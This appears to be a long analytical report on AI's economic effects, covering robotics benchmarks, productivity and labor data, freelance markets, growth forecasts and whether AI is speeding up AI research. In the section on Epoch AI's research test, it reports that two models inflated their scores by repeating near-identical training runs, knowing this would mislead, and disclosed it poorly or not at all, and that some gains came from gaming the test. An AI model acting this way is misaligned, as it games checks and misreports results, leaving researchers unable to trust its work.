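Most job tasks happen in person, and until recently robots could do them only in settings designed for robots. General-purpose models have started to change this. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test in which the model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots.

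Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on. Bayesian Investor's forecast for robots depends on this kind of skill transfer, and this is some of the first direct evidence for it. According to the Anthropic announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model has also used physical robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. However, Anthropic chose these demonstrations, and simulated tests leave out problems such as worn screws and wet floors.

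Robots are further along in factories. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, if a line handles 1,000 parts in a shift, a person or another machine has to deal with about 40 mistakes. A car plant can plan for those mistakes, but lifting a patient with dementia out of bed has to go right every time, in a room that wasn't laid out for a robot.

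## Has AI changed the economic trend so far?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent between October 2025 and November 2026, but US productivity did not jump similarly. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about the average since 1947 and near the bottom of the range for the past two years. Total factor productivity growth shows no break either, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks 12 possible signs of AI-driven explosive growth. As of May, seven of the 12 showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence.

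The job market was soft but far from collapse. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people U.S. employers lay off or fire in an ordinary month. The count excludes jobs that firms never filled because of AI, and it may include cuts they would have made anyway.

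Two figures do look unusual. GDP grew fast in the third quarter, and the share of income going to workers reached a record low.

### Is the growth coming from using AI or from building it?

U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and business investment in AI. A single fast quarter is not remarkable, since growth also passed 4 percent for a quarter in 2023. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not its chips ever earn money. Growth from this kind of investment shows that companies expect AI to be useful.

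The boost to growth also lasts only as long as AI spending keeps rising. If AI investment goes from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing the next year, and if it falls back to 2 percent, it subtracts about a point. Imports shrink the effect further. When a company buys $100 million of imported chips, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and the two cancel out in GDP.

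No official series separates AI from other investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, which make up about 4 percent of GDP, accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary office computers, the calculation doesn't subtract imports, and some of the money and workers would otherwise have gone to other projects. But AI investment has clearly added to growth. Computing equipment has returned to the share of business equipment it held in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Goldman estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. By these counts, building AI has so far created more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated.

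### Why is labor's share of income falling?

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that holds, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December). Stanford rates the rising share that goes to capital as strong evidence, because machines that fully replaced people would push it toward 100 percent. That rating seems too high, since Stanford also describes a "long-running upward trend", so most of the rise came before AI could have had much effect.

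Automation would still produce a falling labor share and ordinary productivity growth in its first years, because a firm stops paying a clerk the day it switches to a program but saves money only as the program gets cheaper. If AI caused some of the recent fall in labor's share, productivity growth should pick up over the next several years. If labor's share keeps falling and productivity growth doesn't pick up, the cause is more likely something else, such as higher profit margins.

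### Are employers hiring fewer people?

The clearest change is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from ADP, a payroll company that serves one in six US workers. They split occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent, while the number in the other three grew about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

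Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, such as home health aide. Treating those jobs as a guide to what would have happened to young programmers without AI is a strong assumption.

Firms seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge that can be learned from textbooks or written procedures. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and their numbers grew in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This fits the results of Epoch AI's test, in which AI systems struggled with unwritten knowledge.

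Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, not causal. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and control for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence started before many people used generative AI. *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes a January working paper that used US unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

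Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would barely show in the national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the ADP sample, and about two-thirds of workers of all ages were in the two most exposed groups. If that share also holds for young workers, a 19 percent shortfall equals just under 1 percent of all jobs at those firms, spread over three and a half years.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it didn't depend on whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, which is hard to explain if AI is the cause. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports a study of job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a research group. In France, for every 10 extra percentage points of exposure to AI, an occupation's vacancies grew 12.4 percent less after ChatGPT's release than those of other occupations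 in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8 and 10.2 percent. Unlike in the American data, the French slowdown was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level ones.

These findings may be compatible. Experienced people change jobs less often, so a firm that stops hiring them shrinks slowly, and vacancies would fall well before payrolls do. Coface and its partners don't claim to have isolated AI's effect either.

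Older data and broader surveys suggest less disruption. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) of the Chicago Fed found in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that employment and wages both grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI was most applicable. Their data end before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks. In an OECD survey described in Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, 39 percent of firms that used AI had added staff over the past year and 11 percent had cut staff, compared with 12 percent of firms without AI that had cut staff. Growing firms may be more likely to buy new tools, so the survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

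### What happened to freelancers?

Freelance platforms should show the effect of AI early, because the work comes as separate projects with written briefs and clients can switch from a person to AI without laying anyone off. The Remote Labor Index also draws its projects from this market.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 people on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes in contract numbers after ChatGPT across job categories with different exposure scores. In translation, the most exposed category, contracts fell about 7 percent relative to a category with no exposure. Over the last four quarters the gap was 9.6 percent. The same estimate implies a loss of only about 2 percent for the median worker, whose exposure score is much lower than a translator's.

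Clients also changed what they looked for in workers. Siddiq and Zhang used each person's profile to predict how much work that person would get, and measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the contribution of skills, education and reputation fell by about 7.8 percent, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1 percent. Some of the drop follows automatically from the fall in contracts, but the contribution of price rose despite that fall. Clients may have concluded that AI makes a cheap translator nearly as good as an expensive one. For these workers, the risk that experience stops earning them more may be larger than the risk of losing their jobs.

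The sample includes only people who won a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026, so it leaves out work that went to people who joined later. If newcomers took some of the translation jobs, demand for translators fell by less than 7 percent.

Projects seem to be getting bigger for the freelancers whom clients still hire. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives figures through April. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher on AI-related posts than on other posts of the same type and month, and hourly contracts ran about 41 percent longer. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, so clients were paying for more work but hardly more per hour. OpenAI and Upwork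 would both benefit from the conclusion that AI brings freelancers more work, and the comparison can't show whether AI made the projects larger or whether clients with large projects are more likely to mention AI.

Upwork's accounts fit this picture. In the second quarter of 2026, active clients fell 4 percent but spending per client rose 5 percent to a record $5,230, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, so total spending was almost flat. A plausible explanation is that clients with small jobs now do them with a chatbot and leave the platform, while the rest hire people for longer jobs that AI can't finish. The company still cut its revenue forecast for the year, from at least $760 million to at most $750 million.

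### What did economists expect?

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. About 20 percent of work was exposed to AI, and he assumed firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all work. Early experiments with writers and customer service agents suggested cost savings of around 15 percent on such tasks. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of about 0.7 percent over the ten years.

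Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* They put values from other studies into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also compared AI with electricity and computers, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points. The formula gives 0.7 points a year if, for example, AI saves a quarter of the cost of tasks that make up 28 percent of the economy.

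Whether 2.1 percent productivity growth supports either forecast depends on the baseline. Growth is no higher than its average since 1947, so by that measure AI has added nothing, as Acemoglu would expect at this stage. But it is 0.6 points higher than from 2007 to 2019, when output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year, and that gain is close to Aghion and Bunel's median forecast. AI probably explains only part of the gain, because growth had already recovered to around 2 percent or more in 2023 and 2024, when few firms were using AI for much.

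Acemoglu's inputs are out of date in one respect, because they are based on chatbots that helped people write, and agents now finish whole projects. The share of work that firms could profitably automate by 2034 must be higher than he assumed, but it is much less certain how much of it they will automate.

### Weak links

If weak links are keeping the totals modest, growth should remain near 2 percent even as models become faster and cheaper at what they already do. Spending should shift toward the work that AI can't do, and growth should pick up only when AI takes on tasks that people now do.

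McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37 percent while the models improved enormously. This seems to fit a weakest-link bottleneck, but profit is a poor measure of what AI contributes. If every accounting firm in a city cuts its costs by a fifth, competition may force them all to lower their fees, and the gain goes to their clients.

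We can learn little about weak links from national totals so far, because weak links matter only when AI changes a lot of work by a large amount. If AI saves 15 percent on 4.6 percent of work, which are Acemoglu's figures, and everything else stays fixed, total output rises by 0.63 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 0.78 percent if σ is 2. That difference is too small to detect in national statistics over ten years. If AI had instead multiplied the output of those same tasks a hundredfold, GDP would have risen 2 percent at a σ of 0.3 and doubled at a σ of 2. GDP has not doubled, so either σ is well below 2 or few firms have made gains on that scale.

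### Slow adoption and the J-curve

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the creation of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. For example, a hospital committee that has to approve a model doesn't work faster because the model improved tenfold in a year. On this view, the gains will grow steadily for a long time and will depend much less on the newest model than on how many firms have reorganized.

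AI adoption is incomplete. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune, although the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. If those daily users got 5 percent more done, national output would rise by 0.8 percent, or 0.2 points a year over four years.

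Interviews at 58 US companies by three economists working for Anthropic suggest why automation takes time. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the study, reports that automation ordered from above often stalls because it needs experts to explain their work to the system, and they are reluctant to help build their own replacement. Much of the AI software that companies bought was obsolete within months. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, but only two had eliminated a job entirely and let someone go. All 58 were Anthropic customers, so the average firm has probably done less with AI.

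By contrast, six startups built around AI estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it. If slow adoption is holding back the totals, older firms should approach that figure as they reorganize. But the startups' estimates are also consistent with weak links. If staff can move freely to the remaining tasks, the formula from earlier in the report gives a fourfold gain at a σ of 0.3 once AI does about 62 percent of the work. A software company could conceivably reach that share, but a hospital or a builder might never do so.

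Reorganizing can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes this effect. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. The firm produces 90 units that year, and its measured productivity falls 10 percent because the redesign isn't counted as output. The next year all 100 people return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, although the true improvement is 15 percent. The paper estimates that, because of this kind of unmeasured investment around computers and software, the true level of US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official one by 2017.

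If AI is following the same curve, several years of unusually fast growth should come next, even if the models stop improving. Growth of 2.1 percent doesn't look like the bottom of a J-curve, but it could combine a dip in firms that are reorganizing with gains in firms that have finished.

### Gains the statistics miss

GDP counts what people buy. If a household uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $300 for, GDP falls by $300 even though the household is better off. When accountants close the books a week sooner for the same fee, the extra speed may not count as output. Employees also keep some of the gain as free time. One manager in the Anthropic interviews complained that staff used the ten hours a week AI saved them to walk the dog. The company still paid for those hours, so its output per paid hour didn't change.

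If this explanation is right, people will report saving more and more time and will be willing to pay more and more for tools they now get free, while GDP stays on its old trend. Official figures would catch up only if statistical agencies changed their methods.

Measurement errors can hide a change in the trend, though, only if they keep growing. If the statistics missed half a point of growth every year before ChatGPT and miss half a point now, the trend is unaffected. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, hiding an extra half point would require $150 billion of new uncounted benefits every year, or around $550 per adult. That is believable for one year, but after ten years the average adult would be getting more than $5,000 a year in benefits missing from the accounts, and it would be strange if nobody had noticed. Mismeasurement can probably explain a shortfall now but not a lasting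 one.

### How long before anyone can tell?

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year because of recessions, oil prices and revisions to the data. Suppose it typically strays 1.2 points from its trend in a given year, and that economists know the old trend exactly. A change in the trend then stands out from the noise, by the usual statistical standard, after this many years:

| Extra growth per year | Comparable forecast | Years before it stands out |
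|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Acemoglu's upper limit | about 580 |
| 0.4 points | Jones and Tonetti, if past patterns continue | 36 |
| 0.7 points | Aghion and Bunel's median | 12 |
| 2 points | A doubling of the historical growth rate | under 2 |

The data from 2025 and 2026 rule out the possibility that AI had already doubled US growth for several years. They can't distinguish between the smaller forecasts, and for now the three explanations predict nearly the same totals. The build-out makes the comparison harder because it raises GDP now and could lower it later, for reasons unrelated to how useful AI is.

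Some of the evidence also predates the latest AI systems. The Upwork contract data end in March 2026 and the ADP payroll data in June, while more than half of the progress on the Remote Labor Index came after July. Productivity figures for 2027 will be the first to cover a full year in which firms could buy systems that finish two in five freelance projects.

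## Could AI break with the past before it replaces workers at nearly every task?

By the time those figures arrive, AI may be doing much more of the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner's objection to the five-step argument rests on this possibility. AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce, and automating their jobs would add almost nothing to GDP directly. But the researchers' work produces better AI, which might then take over everyone else's jobs far faster than machines have in the past. Weak links in the rest of the economy might then be automated quickly, even if they hold back output as much as Jones and Tonetti think.

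### How the loop works

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI makes AI research more productive, and that research produces better AI. But a model can improve at general tasks without improving at the ones that hold research back, and more research doesn't always lead to a better model.

Even when both steps work, the loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to double its AI's ability, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last because the easy ideas are found first. If each doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research, every doubling takes a year. If each doubling triples the speed, the second takes eight months and the third about five, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If each doubling raises the speed by only 50%, the second takes 16 months and the third about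 21.

### Weak links inside the laboratory

AI research is a job with many tasks, and AI does some of them much better than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), between March and October the company's agents' completion rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent at launching one and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

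Computing power is the most obvious limit, because a new training idea is of little use until someone tests it, and testing takes chips. If a laboratory spends half its research budget on chips and half on people, and AI then does an unlimited amount of the work the people did, the formula for infinitely productive tasks implies that research would go 1.35 times as fast at a σ of 0.3 and twice as fast at 0.5. If people account for only a quarter of the budget, which may be closer to the truth at the largest laboratories, the figures fall to 1.13 and 1.33.

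Researchers also have to wait for results. If a project takes one week of planning and coding and three weeks of training, making the planning and coding instant still leaves three weeks. A laboratory with enough chips could run ten projects at once, but that doesn't help when the design of the second project depends on the result of the first.

Someone also has to choose what to work on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 percent. Scientists may be drifting toward subjects with plenty of data, where AI works best. This drift is not inevitable, since basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts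 the shapes of proteins.

Competition could also discourage firms from using AI to seek breakthroughs. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, automating more research tasks at first encourages firms to combine distant ideas. Past some point, firms can turn back to small improvements, because rivals with the same AI would soon overtake any breakthrough. AI laboratories also compete using similar tools, though the model isn't specifically about them.

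### Do bottlenecks stop the loop?

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote the weak-link essay) argued in 2025 that research has its own version of Baumol's cost disease. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarize it, research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks that limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. If AI writes code and searches the literature for free, researchers will spend nearly all their time on the remaining steps.

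Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reach a different conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model a network of innovation in which progress in one area can speed up research in others. In their model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of how fast automation would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating. It keeps the assumption that each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last, so research has to double in speed each time just to hold progress steady. It also assumes that people are the only bottleneck and that they move to whichever tasks AI can't do. At a σ of 0.3, research then doubles in speed whenever the human share of tasks falls by 38 percent. If people do 20 percent of research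 tasks today, their share has to fall to about 12 percent with the next doubling of AI's ability, then to 8 and then to 5. Progress keeps accelerating if automation is faster than this, even though people are still essential at every stage, and slows if automation is slower. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the human share has to fall by more than half each time.

Benjamin Jones and Davidson's group therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hard steps eventually stop the acceleration unless their number shrinks quickly enough, and the two sides differ on how long the steps stay hard. Chips are a difficult case because experiments run on them, and agents that take over more of the researchers' tasks don't reduce the need for experiments. For the acceleration to continue, either each experiment has to yield more, or chip research and data center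 construction have to speed up too.

Economists have little data to settle this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work an estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in its model with economic feedback, and ways to model research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running.

### Is AI research already going faster?

METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9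 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is above the 1.35 limit in the earlier example, which had a σ of 0.3 and a budget split evenly between chips and people. If METR is right, either chips and researchers substitute for each other more easily than the example assumes, or AI is also getting more out of each chip.

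The doubling is best treated as a rough figure. Infobae reports that METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact the roughly 100-page report and removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details would show other companies how to go faster.

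METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its final view. Thezvi takes the finding to mean that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", which is a stronger claim than METR's.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence, since people answered quick polls on Slack. Even if the figure is accurate, the company as a whole could have gained much less. By Amdahl's law, if 44 percent of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed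 the same, the whole would be about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this means each researcher's output more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation. A researcher's output can also double without the laboratory's progress doubling, if the extra experiments have to wait for chips.

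A survey at OpenAI gives a lower figure. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. Losing 30 percent of its chips should reduce a team's output by at most about 30 percent, because the people and the other chips are still there. Researchers who would give up no more than that are therefore valuing the agents at a 1.4-fold boost in output or less. When asked about giving up staff instead, they gave a median answer of 40 percent, which allows a boost of up to 1.7-fold. The questions were hypothetical, but considering a trade makes people think about the agents' value to the whole team, unlike a question about personal productivity.

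In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to revise about 88 percent of code changes. The share that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

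Google's index of its models' abilities had risen 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, and a true speed-up of that size would be hard to distinguish from none with half a year of data. It also matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two studies may not conflict.

At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop later AI, had sped up Google's progress (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Google had released more models by then, and things may have changed since the October report. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, and the October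 report had attributed Argon's above-trend score to investment and computing power. Without a measurement that separates the effect of self-improvement from that of spending, Kavukcuoglu's remark is much weaker evidence than the report.

In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. If METR's November estimate is roughly right, this speedup has now happened. People still run the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant, but the company's models are improving faster than before.

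### Can AI do the research itself?

For the loop to run without people, AI would have to come up with new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this directly. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it.

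Neither model came close to matching the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slower training and excluded improvements that came from gaming the test, 15 percent remained, and that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

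Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, and if they typically stray by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the average run. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all, so a researcher had to check everything. This is the same weak link as the faulty experiment in Epoch's workplace test.

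Fable 5 did not match the human result even when Epoch gave it the human paper. Neither did two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the technique and got the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The test covers one invention and a handful of models, and they say recent models do far better at it than models from a year earlier would have.

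METR's study of Anthropic supports the same view. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

If AI learned to choose experiments better than people do, it would also ease the shortage of chips, which adding more agents alone can't do. A laboratory that needed half as many experiments to learn the same things would be in a similar position to one with twice as many chips for experiments. The gain would be smaller if most of the laboratory's computing went to a few large, unavoidable training runs.

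### What do forecasters expect?

Many people who follow AI research closely expect AI to take it over soon. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead research there by the middle of 2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. In an October report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin in 3 to 12 months, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*.

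The same article reports that Google DeepMind itself was more cautious, rating the risk of AI speeding up AI research as low for now, based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a feedback loop doesn't by itself imply any particular rate of growth, and that better research assistance could shorten some cycles without an abrupt rise in general ability. Cautious forecasts have proved too low this year, though. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

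The forecasts depend heavily on what a doubling of speed means. If it is the early part of a rising curve, the next doubling could come soon. If AI has sped up the easy parts of research and people still do the rest, the gain could level off, as the fast group's contribution did in the two-group example. One year of data fits both possibilities. The measurements may also get worse as they become more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

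### Would faster AI research mean faster economic growth?

Even if the loop ran at full speed, AI that could do all cognitive work and nothing else would bring only the one-time gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate. For growth to keep accelerating, the better AI would also have to lead to robots that can do physical work, and someone would have to build them. Aschenbrenner is therefore arguing about how quickly AI could remove the economy's weak links, not that growth could take off while they remain.

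Growth could break clearly with its past trend before AI replaces workers at nearly every task. If a doubling in the pace of AI progress also doubled the historical pace of automation, the boost to annual growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues would rise from 2.4 percentage points to 4.9, with people still doing a large share of the work. But automation may not speed up that much. Anthropic's index measures well-specified tasks on a computer, and doubling the rate of improvement on a benchmark doesn't by itself make a hospital reorganize twice as fast.

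### Superhuman in one field

AI can also break with the past in a single field and barely affect the economy. An AI that could settle any open question in pure mathematics within a week would do far more than partly help mathematicians with their jobs, but plumbing and medical care would not improve that week.

Even infinite productivity at a task adds little to GDP if the task has a small share of spending and its output is a poor substitute for that of other tasks. Suppose pure mathematics accounts for 0.1 percent of spending, which is probably too high. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, infinite productivity at mathematics would raise GDP by about 0.04 percent, or roughly eight days of ordinary growth.

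This cost-share calculation leaves out the value other fields get from the results, which is the main reason to pay for research. Bazzichi and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred by a flaw in its main mirror. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening, saving many lives. That gain took time and depended on other people's work, so a large number of new theorems would probably raise output slowly, after scientists and engineers found uses for them.

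In drug development, superhuman performance at one stage leaves the next stage as the weak link. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test in patients. If AI makes discovery instant, drugs arrive a third sooner, but the number of trials still limits how many reach patients. AI could do more by sending better candidates into those trials. If one candidate in ten succeeds now and two in ten succeed with AI, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. Evidence for this is limited so far. In research that Bazzichi and colleagues review, AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty, and at firms whose own experts could filter out its false leads.

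### Why harms could come before the benefits

The production formula bears out Jones's warning that weak links can speed up AI's harms as well as slow its benefits. Take an economy with 20 equally important tasks, change the output of one of them and hold the others fixed:

| Output of the one task | Total output at σ = 0.3 | Total output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | +2.2% | +23% |
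| Twice as much | +1.8% | +4.2% |
| Half as much | −7.6% | −2.9% |
| A tenth as much | −65% | −6.7% |

When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, improving one of them tenfold raises output by about 2 percent, while losing nine-tenths of it cuts output by about two-thirds. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, the gains are larger than the losses. So anyone who expects weak links to hold back AI's contribution to growth for decades has the same reason to worry more about damage to a single essential system. AI could cause that kind of damage long before it could do most jobs, because the skills involved may be narrow ones that it is already very good at.

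The table probably overstates the loss. The formula doesn't account for people repairing what breaks, keeping stocks and moving to where they are needed. During the pandemic, US output fell by only about 9 percent even though whole industries closed. A short interruption to payments or electricity would cost far less than a permanent loss of nine-tenths of either, though it could still be AI's largest economic effect that year.

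Weak links also constrain people who want to cause harm. A complicated attack takes many steps, and if AI can do nine out of ten, someone still has to do the tenth. Jones's argument is strongest where the whole attack happens on a computer, and weaker where it needs materials, skilled manual work or months of trial and error. The history of automation offers little evidence about this, because past machines couldn't plan.

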